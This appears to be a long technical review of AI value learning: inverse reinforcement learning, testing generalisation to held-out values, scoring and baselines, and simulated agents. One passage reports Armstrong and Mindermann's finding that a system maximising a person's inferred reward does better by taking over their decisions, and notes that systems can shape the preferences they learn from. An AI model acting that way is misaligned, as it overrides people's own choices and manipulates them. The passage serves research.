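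Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. In one case, they assume only that the viewer's average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then learn the best option by assuming that it is the viewer's latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to learn how the other options compare. If the viewer ends up watching only thrillers, the observer can't tell whether they would prefer a comedy or a horror film if no thriller were available.

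Their stronger assumption is that the viewer's choices come to follow the Boltzmann pattern. The choice frequencies then reveal the whole reward function, up to a constant. Suppose the viewer picks thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and horror 10%. With the noise parameter set to one, the reward for thrillers is log(0.7/0.2) ≈ 1.25 higher than for comedies, and the reward for comedies is log(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69 higher than for horror. Comedies can be ranked second only because the viewer does not always pick thrillers. The result covers only options that the viewer has had the chance to pick.

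Economists have worked with assumptions like these for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with structural econometrics, which infers preferences from choices to predict how people would respond to new policies. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been high and has varied little, so there was hardly any record of how people behave under a lower one. Researchers estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol made most Danes better off, raised revenue and cut emissions. Google Maps applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust report a 16–24% improvement in route quality. The Danish simulations changed the taxes but kept the drivers' estimated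 values the same, and the improvement in route quality doesn't show that the system can serve a driver with unfamiliar values.

AI safety researchers call these cases narrow value learning, in which a system learns what people want within a task. Ambitious value learning would capture everything a person cares about, well enough for a powerful system to act on it without supervision. A navigation app can find routes for drivers who avoid hills without knowing their reasons, and drivers soon notice if it goes wrong. An ambitious system has to work in situations nobody has been in, where it could confuse what people want with their mistakes without anyone noticing. But a narrow task can still involve an unseen value, as in the kosher kitchen.

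### Deriving one value from another

De Font-Reaulx's value generalization problem is that people care about far more outcomes than they will ever show. This problem belongs to the ambitious version, and de Font-Reaulx observes that it grows with a system's power. A system that picks the next song needs to know only someone's taste in music, which Spotify can predict from other listeners' tastes. A more powerful system would need to know people's values about new technologies and unprecedented disasters, for which there are no earlier cases to learn from.

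The proposed solution rests on an argument about how values are connected:

1. People value many outcomes because of what they expect those outcomes to lead to. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu.
2. How much she values the vaccination therefore depends on how much she minds flu and how far she thinks the vaccination protects her.
3. An observer can estimate both, from her behaviour and from knowing what people are generally like.
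4. So the observer can work out how she would value something that she has never encountered.

For the first premise, de Font-Reaulx cites neuroscientific evidence that the brain computes expected values, along with everyone's ability to predict what strangers want. A formula makes the second exact. The value of an outcome *o* is its intrinsic value *r*(*o*) plus its impact on each further outcome *x* that it affects:

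*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*),

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [*V*(*x*)P(*x* | *o*) + *V*(not *x*)P(not *x* | *o*)] − [*V*(*x*)P(*x* | not *o*) + *V*(not *x*)P(not *x* | not *o*)].

Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and thinks that vaccination cuts her risk from 40% to 10%. The impact of vaccination is then −1 − (−4) = 3. If she also dislikes needles, with an intrinsic value of −1, the injection is worth 2 to her. A nasal spray that protects equally well would be worth 3, so an observer can predict that she would choose the spray before anyone has offered it to her. If she were already immune, the impact would be zero and she would have no reason to accept the injection. A system that had learned only that Miriam finds vaccinations rewarding would wrongly predict that she would still accept it.

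One of the argument's two weak points is the term *r*(*o*). De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume on a man who exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason why he hates pain. Such a chain of reasons has to end in a basic value, and no other value predicts what that basic value is. The method therefore works well from ends to means. An observer who knows that the household robot's new owners keep Jewish dietary law can infer the need for separate pans and much about the shopping, but could infer neither from knowing only that they value thrift and hygiene. De Font-Reaulx denies that human values are irreducibly complex, but how far the method generalises depends on how few basic values people have and how widely they share them, and the paper does not count those values.

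Working backwards from means to ends is possible but less certain. Miriam's injection suggests that she wants to avoid flu, but she might be having the injection because her employer insists. Either motive fits what she does, just as different rewards can fit the same behaviour.

The other weak point is that people reason inconsistently. The formula uses the person's own beliefs, so it can handle someone who refuses a vaccine because they wrongly think it useless. It has more trouble with someone who wants to be healthy, knows that smoking is dangerous and smokes anyway. Either this person values something the observer has missed, or they are failing to act on what they value, and their behaviour alone does not show which. The link between social security numbers and prices is even harder for the formula to handle, because no chain of means and ends connects them. The premise that values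 mostly follow from one another by sound reasoning is therefore a normative assumption. It is plausible, and it explains why nearly everybody can predict a stranger's view of scorpions, but it answers Armstrong and Mindermann's argument only for people and topics where it is roughly true.

### Structure that people share

Basic values may also be related in ways other than as means and ends. Schwartz's theory sorts them by motive into ten types: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. The types form a circle in roughly that order. Neighbouring types, such as achievement and power, have compatible motives, while types on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict.

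To test this, researchers ask people how important each of several dozen values is as a guiding principle in their lives. They plot the values so that those that tend to matter to the same people lie close together. Schwartz's first large test, in 1992, covered 20 countries. Surveys in some 80 countries have since broadly supported the circle, although neighbouring types of value are often not clearly separated. Some samples from sub-Saharan Africa fitted the circle poorly. Schwartz and colleagues thought the questionnaire was too abstract, and they found a better fit in South Africa and Uganda with a plainer one.

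Researchers have found structure related to the circle inside language models. The circle gives a system a reasonable first guess about a newcomer's values. If the robot's new owners value tradition highly, they probably value stimulation less. But this is a tendency across many people, and any one household may be an exception. The guess is also coarse, because a system that knows how much someone values tradition still doesn't know which tradition they follow.

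People also largely agree about which actions resemble each other. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this kind of shared structure directly. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi ride. They recruited 200 people to rate the actions from 0 to 100, with 20 people rating each of ten qualities, including morality, honesty, fairness and loyalty. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, pair by pair.

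Each learning agent received a fixed table of similarities between the actions, produced by one of about 20 language models, but never saw the text. It had to learn the ratings by trial and error. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions and received the average human rating for that action, with slight noise added. It learned on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 with learning switched off.

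Agents generally did better on the new actions when their similarity table agreed more closely with people's. The rank correlation between this agreement and the average rating of the chosen actions was 0.63 for morality, 0.61 for integrity, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. The correlations were weaker during learning, ranging from 0.08 for honesty to 0.36 for morality. For morality, the similarities between old and new actions mattered most, with a correlation of 0.77.

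Better language models might be better in other ways too, so the researchers gradually blended each model's table with the human one, and performance improved. They also compared agents using the human table with agents that judged two actions similar if their descriptions were about equally long. These are some of the results on the 25 new actions:

| Quality | Average rating of chosen actions: human table | Length table | Choices rated below 50, per 1,000: human table | Length table |
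|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 85 | 51 | 3 | 430 |
| Morality | 71 | 52 | 18 | 438 |
| Honesty | 72 | 48 | 75 | 547 |
| Compassion | 58 | 40 | 410 | 562 |

Even with the human table, the agents chose an action that people rated as more callous than compassionate in 41% of rounds. This may be partly because few of the 50 actions are compassionate.

Another exception was the difficulty of an action, where closer agreement with people brought no significant benefit on new actions and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.24). The researchers suspect this is because difficulty depends on the individual. Morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty were also exceptions, in that agents with more human-like tables made slightly more bad choices while learning. Those choices were mostly actions rated just under 50, and the same agents made far fewer very bad choices. The evidence for faster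 learning comes from simulations with artificial ratings, because the agents learning from human ratings all had the same number of rounds. When the researchers let nine large language models choose directly from the text, most hardly ever chose badly, and the correlation with average rating fell to 0.1.

The researchers held out actions but kept the quality and the raters the same, and averaging across 20 English-speaking Americans removed most of the disagreement between individuals. The results support the idea that a value generalises more reliably to new outcomes when a system groups outcomes as people do. The failure on difficulty is a hint that a person whose values differ from the average would be harder to serve.

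### Predicting a value and endorsing it

Correctly predicting what someone values does not settle whether a system should act on it. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health. A good predictor would expect this person to want cigarettes, and could also predict that they would stop wanting them if they knew the facts. The paper leaves open whether an AI system should serve the person's current wish or the one they would have if they knew the facts, and more data about smokers would not settle this.

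Always serving the better-informed wish is also risky. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system designed to maximise a person's inferred reward does better by taking over their decisions if the person is not fully rational. Their formal model does not represent the person's wish to decide for themselves. A system can also change the behaviour it learns from, as when a manipulative advertisement leads people to buy a product and the advertiser concludes that they really like it. The system would then accurately predict preferences that it had helped to create.

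## How should a test on held-out values be built and scored?

To test generalisation, an experimenter keeps some data out of training and scores the system on it afterwards. What the score means depends on which data were held out.

| Kept out of training | What a good score shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Some questions, answered by training users | The system can extend known people's values to new situations | That it can serve anyone else |
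| Some people | It works for strangers from the same population | That their values were unfamiliar |
| A whole group, such as the members of one religion | It works across a social boundary | That the group's values differ from other people's on the questions used |
| Some weightings of familiar values | It can recombine criteria it has already learned | That it can acquire a new criterion |
| A whole value | It can deal with a criterion missing from this training data | That the model had never met the criterion elsewhere |

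"Unseen" data can mean any of these. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained language models on American opinion polls to predict how a group, such as Southerners, would divide among the answers to a question. They trained on Pew Research Center surveys, then tested on Pew surveys about other topics and on the General Social Survey, which another institution runs. Both tests use new questions but the same 22 groups as training. Only a separate test, on groups missing from training, measures how well the models predict the answers of unfamiliar people.

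Simulated users make it easy to hold out a weighting. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of personalising reward models on three datasets. In one, simulated users take one of two sides on each of expertise, informativeness and style, which allows eight combinations. An experimenter could train on seven and test on the eighth. A test can also break the link between a value and the surface features that accompanied it in training, as *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) does.

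### Leaving out one value system at a time

A dataset may contain a hundred thousand choices but only eight value systems. If the experimenter trains on six and tests on two, the result depends heavily on which two. In leave-one-out testing, the experimenter tests on each of the eight in turn, each time training from scratch on the other seven. *CFD Correction of Open Tip Clearance Flow in a Compressor Cascade* (2026), an engineering paper on airflow, uses this method because it has data for only 12 operating conditions.

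Barreto and colleagues use leave-one-out testing with eight or ten existing reward models standing in for people. These models tended to agree, so the researchers dropped every example on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. Dropping these examples makes the test a better measure of adaptation, but the scores no longer show how well the method would do on ordinary questions.

Results on the held-out value system also must not influence the experimenter's decisions. If the experimenter saves ten versions of a model during training and reports the one that does best on the held-out user, that user's answers have helped choose the model. *CFD Correction of Open Tip Clearance Flow in a Compressor Cascade* treats its results as provisional until it has a strict rule for choosing which version to report. A stricter example is *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*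 (2026), which studies whether the kind of data used to fine-tune a model can be identified from the model. The researchers fixed the data splits and the scoring program before training any models, and ran the program once.

Near-duplicate values can also inflate scores. If the test value is frugality and the training values include thrift, a system can score well without generalising, so experimenters have to remove near-duplicates of the test values from training. The usual method is to compare wording. For *RMGAP*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou and Li (2026) kept only one prompt from each group with the same wording or a very similar meaning. Liu and colleagues merged duplicate values by hand. They also removed every example relevant to any value on their list from the instruction-tuning data they used before DPO.

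However, wording is a poor guide to whether held-out values overlap with those in training. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the similarity of two values' descriptions and how far training on one carried over to the other. A more reliable check would be to find the training users whose choices most resemble the held-out user's, remove them one at a time and see how fast the score falls. A sharp drop after the first removal would suggest that the system had been relying on a near-duplicate.

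### What the model has already read

Most current systems start from a language model pretrained on text about almost every value system that people have written down. An experimenter can remove every kosher household from the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data will still have included Jewish dietary law. If the model then serves a kosher household well, it may be generalising from the other households, or it may be using what it learned about Jewish dietary law in pretraining.

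A test on held-out values should separate recall from transfer, even if a company selling household robots might not care which one its system uses. Recall won't help with values that nobody has written about, such as the customs of a small community or one person's private rules, so a test that can't separate the two can't predict how the system will handle those values.

A model also picks up value leanings in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with identical data and settings. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma versions did,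 while the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The base models already differed in the same way.

The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stabilised. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many. Experiments on held-out values often use far less data. Liu and colleagues used 4,000 comparisons per value. So if the held-out value is friendship and the base model is Gemma, part of a good score may come from the base model. Repeating the test on base models with different leanings would help show whether it does.

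The easiest remedy is a prompted baseline, in which the experimenter tests the model before alignment training, giving it the same description or examples of the held-out value that the trained model gets. Suh and colleagues did this with a measure of error on which a perfect prediction scores 0 and treating all answers as equally common scores 0.178. When told which group to imitate, an older model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.173, barely better than treating all answers as equally common, while a newer one with 70 billion scored 0.138. Fine-tuning reduced these errors to 0.106 and 0.094. Pretraining had therefore already given the larger model about half of the improvement that would otherwise seem to come from fine-tuning.

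This baseline gives only a minimum for the knowledge already in a model, because a poor prompt may fail to draw it out. When Suh and colleagues reworded the instruction, the 70-billion-parameter model's error rose from 0.138 to 0.209, which is worse than the even guess. Experimenters should therefore try several prompts and report the best result. Even then, fine-tuning on other groups may mainly teach a model to express knowledge it already had about the held-out group. Beating a prompted baseline is necessary but not sufficient to show transfer.

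Invented values avoid this problem because the model can't have read about them. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) made up 48 "silly" norms, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". A newcomer, played by a small language model, joined two other models in a debate about exam questions. The other two followed a norm unknown to the newcomer and shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed it too. A newcomer with a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to pick up the norm, even when the researchers used a frontier model. Adding a component designed to look for norms helped a lot, but the results varied with the type of norm. The newcomers also copied irrelevant habits the researchers had given the other models, and in one case described them as part of the norm.

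The simulated users of Barreto and colleagues serve a similar purpose, because they judge responses by features such as the number of adverbs, which there is no general reason to like or dislike. Given ten of a user's choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both from 2024, predicted the rest no better than chance. A reward model trained on other users' choices reached about 70% accuracy with the same ten examples. Newer language models may do better, but the result suggests that recall helps little in predicting these preferences.

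Replacing a word with "brimble" is a style rule, though, and nobody has to weigh it against honesty or kindness. A more realistic test would invent a value that has reasons behind it and sometimes conflicts with familiar ones. For instance, a community might hold that every borrowed object must be returned slightly improved, and its members might disagree about whether this matters more than returning things on time. The experimenter would have to check that an untrained model scores at chance, and would also have to decide how strange to make the value. A model can guess a value close to familiar ones from its training data, but no system could infer one unrelated to anything in training without examples.

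Experimenters could also train a small model from scratch and choose all its training text, so that any value they left out would be new to the model. But small models understand language less well, so a failure might reflect poor comprehension rather than an inability to generalise, and a larger model might behave differently. Filtering a large model's training text is harder, because text can reflect a value without discussing it. Someone who removed every discussion of Jewish dietary law would also have to search cookery books, novels and restaurant reviews for indirect references.

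### Comparing an estimator with an imitator

An experiment that compares a value estimator with an imitator should use the same base model, the same people, equally informative data, the same examples from the new person and the same computing budget for both. Otherwise, a difference in one of these may explain why one method does better.

The base model matters, as the findings about Llama and Gemma show, and so does the source of the test responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, regardless of their training data. It is therefore safer to take the test responses from several models, as Zhou and Li did with seven.

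A fair comparison counts the computation each system uses after training as well as during it. In one test, Barreto and colleagues used their estimator to pick the best of up to 40 candidate responses. An imitator that writes a single response uses much less computation. The experimenter could have the imitator write 40 responses and submit the most typical one, or limit both systems to one response.

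Information is the hardest thing to equalise between demonstrations and comparisons, because they show different things. Someone who picks the best of 16 work rotas gives up to four bits of information (log₂ 16) but has to look at all 16, while a choice between two rotas gives at most one bit. Comparisons can also show how a person ranks two mediocre options, which demonstrations rarely do.

Liu and colleagues' experiments illustrate the difficulty of comparing training methods, although they used both DPO and SFT to check that their results were robust, not to find the better method. For DPO, they took 4,000 comparisons per value from existing datasets and started with models that could already follow instructions. For SFT, they generated 5,000 new prompts per value, with responses steered towards that value, and started with base models. Any difference between the results could therefore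 come from the prompts, the responses or the starting models as easily as from the training method.

One solution is to build both datasets from the same decisions. When a person chooses between two responses, the imitator trains on the chosen response and the estimator trains on the pair. The estimator still has an advantage because its data include the rejected response. Training the imitator to predict the choice from both responses would remove this advantage, but for single choices the two methods would then be the same. A sensible compromise is to run the comparison twice, once with the same decisions and once with data that took people equally long to produce. If the same method does better both times, the difference in information is less likely to explain the result.

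### What to compare the score with

A score of 84% for new users means little unless we know how often those users agree with the majority. Dong and colleagues calculated this for each user. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, their five users, the annotators who had contributed most, agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. A system with no information about individual users could therefore score 84% by predicting the majority's choice. In a dataset of eight simulated users, agreement ranged from 33% to 93%, which leaves much more room for personalisation to improve the score.

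The first baseline should be the population average, a single model trained on everyone's pooled choices. A second is to find the training user whose choices are most like the new user's and apply that person's model unchanged. If this does as well as the new method, the method may only be matching each new user to a similar training user. When Dong and colleagues tried this second baseline on new simulated users, it did only marginally better than the population average.

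The upper baseline is a model trained fully on the new user. Dong and colleagues trained such models on about 100,000 examples and treated the result as an upper bound. But they also found that some methods that pool data across users beat individual models by up to 6% for users in the training set, so the bound is not strict. The experimenter can then report how much of the gap between the two baselines a method closes. If the population average scores 60%, the fully trained model 80% and the new method 70%, the method has closed half the gap.

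### Choosing a score

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the system gives the higher score to the response that the person prefers. Guessing gets 50%. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of cases in which the system ranks the preferred response above all the alternatives, so with four responses guessing gets 25%. A system that always ranks the preferred response second out of four gets two of the three comparisons involving that response right, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%, but its best-of-four accuracy is zero.

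Best-of-N accuracy reflects how developers use reward models more closely than accuracy on pairs does, because a policy optimised against a reward model moves towards the responses with the highest scores. Of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the best reached 70% on pairs and 49% on best-of-four. These results are not evidence about held-out values, because the preferences concern style, such as formality and conciseness, each prompt indicates the style it needs, and Zhou and Li did not control the models' training data.

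Neither measure takes account of how bad a mistake is. Regret does. It is the value of the best available choice minus the value of the system's choice, both judged by the person's true reward. The held-out user in the rota example valued rotas A, B and C at 0.34, 0.78 and 0.70. A system that picks C has a regret of 0.08, and one that picks A has a regret of 0.44, though both would count simply as wrong on best-of-three accuracy. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use regret to define alignment. If *V*\*(*s*) is the most that any policy can achieve from situation *s* under the person's reward, and *V*^π(*s*) is what policy π achieves, then the policy is ε-aligned when

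*V*\*(*s*) − *V*^π(*s*) ≤ ε for every situation *s*.

Experimenters can calculate regret exactly only if they know the true reward, which usually requires a simulation. Brown and colleagues also prove that a short test can establish exact alignment (ε = 0) if the robot behaves rationally and shares the person's reward features. A robot may lack the relevant feature for a value absent from its training, and then the guarantee does not apply.

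When the target is a group rather than a person, the system should predict how the group's answers are distributed. Suh and colleagues measure the error by Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn the prediction into the true distribution, multiplied by how far it must move. Suppose a question has four answers, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and the distance between the two ends counts as 1. If the prediction is right except that it places 30% of the group one step too far along, the error is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. If it places that 30% at one end when they belong at the other, the error is 0.3. Two samples of the same group also differ slightly, so the lowest error to expect is above zero. Suh and colleagues estimated this minimum at 0.031 by resampling the human answers.

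An average score can hide the people a system fails. If it predicts seven users with 80% accuracy and an eighth with 33%, the average is 74%. The worst-group score is 33%. Dong and colleagues found that a pooled model failed the one simulated user who usually disagreed with the majority, while a separate model for that user did not. The worst-group score requires plenty of data for each group, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low. If a system serves ten groups equally well but each group's score has a standard error of five points, the lowest score will on average be about eight points below the true value.

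For few-shot transfer, the most informative result is an adaptation curve, which plots the score against the number of examples from the new person. Dong and colleagues measured it at 30, 100 and 300 comparisons. Suppose systems A and B both score 60% with no examples. A scores 70% after 30 examples and 73% after 300, while B scores 62% after 30 and 78% after 300. A is better for a chatbot with a new user, and B is better for a robot that a family will use for years. A test at only 30 or only 300 examples would show just one of these advantages.

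### Inconsistent people and uncertain scores

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so even a perfect model of someone's values will not predict all of their choices. Dong and colleagues suggest that people's consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. Consistency tends to be lower when people have no strong view or when the options are nearly the same. Simulated users usually have perfect consistency, so a score on them can't be compared with a score on real people.

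An experimenter can estimate the ceiling, the highest accuracy any method could reach, by asking some questions twice. Suppose each question has two options and a person departs from their settled view at random on one question in ten. The best possible predictor would score 90%, but the person's two sets of answers would agree only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so the agreement rate understates the ceiling. If the population average scores 80% for this person and a new method scores 85%, the method has gained 5 of the 10 available points.

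Systems can also rank the same responses differently when a prompt is reworded. Zhou and Li wrote each prompt in three ways and checked whether a model ranked the four responses identically each time. The reward model with the best pairwise accuracy gave identical rankings in 58% of cases, while a 7-billion-parameter language model that ranked all four responses at once did so in under 2%. A result for a held-out value should therefore be an average over several descriptions of it.

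Uncertainty is easy to underestimate because tests usually have many more questions than value systems. Suppose a system answers 100 questions for each of ten held-out people and is right 70% of the time. Treating these as 1,000 independent results gives a 95% margin of error of about three points. But the system may be much more accurate for some people than others. If the ten individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin for the wider population is about nine points. Asking each person 1,000 questions would hardly reduce it, because there would still be only ten people.

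The experimenter should treat each value system as one observation. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* includes two models trained on each dataset. Their results are not independent, so the researchers also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole datasets. In a test on ten people's values, the experimenter would draw ten of those people at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the average score, and do this a thousand times to see how much the average varies. If several of the people share a culture and the claim is about new cultures, the experimenter should resample cultures instead. Similarly, for each base model and method, Liu and colleagues have more than 3,000 scores for how training on one value affects another, but these come from only 49 trained models.

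When a test holds out only a few value systems, a method may win on most of them by luck. If two equally good methods are compared on eight held-out value systems and there are no ties, one of them will win on at least six about 29% of the time. Only a win on all eight would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

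## What happens in simulated worlds where the true values are known?

In a simulation, the designer writes the true reward, so an experimenter can measure regret exactly instead of estimating it from people's inconsistent choices. The designer can also change the environment while keeping the values the same, or create an agent whose values no training agent shares. The best-known experiments changed only the environment.

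### The same goal in a different maze

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran the classic test of whether a learned reward transfers better than a learned policy. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy alongside a classifier, which estimates whether each step came from the expert or from the policy. The policy learns to take steps that the classifier attributes to the expert, the classifier retrains on the new steps, and the two alternate until the classifier can only guess. If action *a* leads from situation *s* to *s*′, the classifier's estimate that the step came from the expert is

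*D* = exp *f*(*s*, *s*′) / [exp *f*(*s*, *s*′) + π(*a* | *s*)], where *f*(*s*, *s*′) = *g*(*s*) + γ*h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*).

After training, *g* serves as the reward and *h* is no longer needed. The two *h* terms have the same form as potential-based shaping, so they can absorb rewards that make no difference in the training environment but could mislead an agent in another one.

The imitation baseline, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also trains a policy against a classifier. But its classifier ends up giving every step a probability of one half, which is useless as a reward, so GAIL can transfer only its policy to a new environment.

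In the first test, a moving point had to reach a target in a maze. During training it had to go round a wall on the left, and then the researchers moved the wall so that the only way round was on the right. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant learned to run, after which the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. Systems with a reward could retrain in the changed world. These are the average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

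| What the system carried over | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward that depends only on the situation | −8.8 | 130 |
| AIRL reward that also depends on the action | −31.2 | −41 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −59 |
| The true reward, for comparison | −8.5 | 316 |

In the maze, the situation-only reward left almost no regret. With the ant, it closed about half of the gap between the policy copied by GAIL and retraining on the true reward. The copied policy had no chance to practise in the changed world, but practice alone does not explain the difference. The AIRL agent whose reward included actions did practise there, and it did about as badly as the copied policy because its reward favoured the old route through the maze, which the wall now blocked. Whether a reward transferred therefore depended on its form.

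Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward works under any change in how the environment responds to actions if four conditions hold:

1. The true reward depends only on the situation.
2. So does the learned reward.
3. The learned reward produces the best behaviour in the training environment.
4. The situations in the training environment are sufficiently connected. Two situations are linked if a single step from some situation can lead to either of them, and chains of such links must join every situation to every other.

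The fourth condition fails, for instance, if a robot has to switch between upstairs and downstairs at every step. A spurious bonus for being upstairs would not change its behaviour, so nobody would notice the bonus until the robot moved to a house where it could stay upstairs.

The first condition fits human values poorly because many of them concern how someone acts. If a robot breaks a plate and lies about it, the kitchen may end up the same as if it had told the truth. A situation-only reward can penalise the lie only if the designer records it as part of the situation. The restriction can also lower performance when nothing changes between training and testing. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 892 with the situation-only reward and 1,840 without the restriction.

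As Fu and colleagues state, the reward stayed the same in these tests and only the dynamics changed, so the results are evidence about generalisation to new situations but not to new values.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) changed the goal as well. Its system learns from demonstrations of many related tasks, then infers the reward for a new task from one demonstration. In the original maze, the system's policy scored −7.4 on new tasks. When the maze changed too, that policy scored −28.9, while a policy retrained on the inferred reward scored −9.0. This suggests that a policy can handle a new goal if it receives an example, and that retraining on the inferred reward helped because the maze had changed. However, the new tasks had the same structure as the old ones, so moving the target is more like reweighting familiar values than introducing a new one.

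### Learning values and their weights

More recent simulations give the agents named values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide the learning into two steps. They first train a neural network as a grounding function, which scores behaviour on each value separately, using comparisons of how much better one course of action serves a single value than another. They then use inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights on these values that best reproduce a particular agent's behaviour.

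The tests used simulated firefighters and drivers. The firefighters weigh professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at any risk). The drivers weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency when choosing routes on a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai.

The researchers tested the grounding function by giving it different sets of weights and checking whether it ranked 1,000 random pairs of behaviours correctly. It ranked about 99% correctly for the firefighters under each of six weightings, and 100% for the drivers under each of ten. The network was trained on one value at a time, so this shows that it could combine values in proportions that were not in its training. But it was given the weights and did not have to infer them. The perfect score for drivers is unsurprising, because the network's three inputs were fuel use, discomfort and travel time, and each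 value was one of these with the sign reversed.

The method inferred the firefighters' weights to within 0.002, but it was less accurate for the drivers. One driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the method inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The inferred weights still produced the same routes. Driving on fast roads in this network also tends to use less fuel, so it is hard to tell from a driver's routes whether the driver cares about speed or fuel use.

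The error would matter if the roads changed. Suppose a new road saves one unit of time, uses four more units of fuel and is equally comfortable. This driver would take it, because they give time a weight of 0.67 and fuel a weight of zero. A system with the inferred weights would avoid it, because the net gain would be 0.447 − 4 × 0.148 = −0.145.

The researchers inferred each agent's weights from its complete policy, not from a sample of its behaviour. They did not hold out any agents or values.

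### What leaving out a value would cost

Their published averages still allow a rough calculation of what would happen if a value were missing. Suppose a system has learned only two of the drivers' three values, and a new driver cares only about the third. The table compares the driver's ideal routes with the best routes from any tested weighting of the other two values. Figures are in the units of the missing value, and lower is better.

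| Missing value | Cost of the ideal routes | Lowest cost without the value | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 4.72 | 4.77 | 1% |
| Sustainability | 6.51 | 6.66 | 2% |
| Comfort | 7.18 | 9.47 | 32% |

A system that had never learned efficiency could serve this driver almost perfectly by minimising fuel. Comfort, however, conflicts with both of the other values because the designers made faster roads less comfortable. An experimenter would therefore conclude that the method generalises if only efficiency were held out, but that it doesn't if only comfort were.

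The calculation also favours the system, because it assumes that the system finds the best available weighting for the new driver, which it would have to infer from the driver's choices.

### Grouping agents by their values

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to groups. All agents share one grounding function, and each group has its own weights. The algorithm assigns every agent to the group whose weights best predict its choices, adjusts the weights and the grounding function to fit, and repeats. It also learns a policy, and agents compare examples of its behaviour.

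The simulations included 15 firefighters with five value systems and 28 cars with 14. The cars' values were achievement (reaching the destination), safety and comfort. Half of each agent's initial comparisons were used for training and half for testing, so every agent and every value appeared in training. If one agent had been left out, its value system would still have appeared in training, because three firefighters or two cars shared each system.

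The firefighter results show how misleading accuracy on comparisons can be. The last column gives the largest regret across weightings of the values, using the policies learned for the groups.

| Method | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grouping method, with a fixed set of comparisons | 91.5% | 46.7 |
| Earlier method that asks for comparisons as it learns, without forming groups itself | 92.2% | 1.2 |
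| New method, which does both | 96.8% | 0.2 |

The two earlier methods predicted choices about equally well, but one of them produced policies that the researchers call incompetent. The reward it learned was accurate for the kinds of behaviour in its data but wrong about behaviour that the policy discovered while maximising that reward. A reward model that predicts a new person's choices well may therefore produce a policy that serves that person badly.

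For the cars, the new method predicted 91% of test comparisons, but it merged the 14 value systems into four to six groups. Its scores for achievement and safety matched about 88% of the agents' judgements about those values, while its scores for comfort matched only 75%. The method would probably work less well than the 91% suggests for a new agent who cared mainly about comfort. The researchers also acknowledge that it needs more data from new agents than some personalisation methods for language models.

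### Altruism from a cooking game

When two values are correlated in one setting, observing the same agent in others can help to separate them. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) models altruism as the weight that agents put on others' welfare relative to their own. By placing agents in different groups, the researchers could reliably distinguish what an agent wanted for itself from how much it cared about the others. They could then generate behaviour for any chosen level of altruism, even from a restricted range of demonstrated behaviour, so the method transferred to new weights on familiar criteria.

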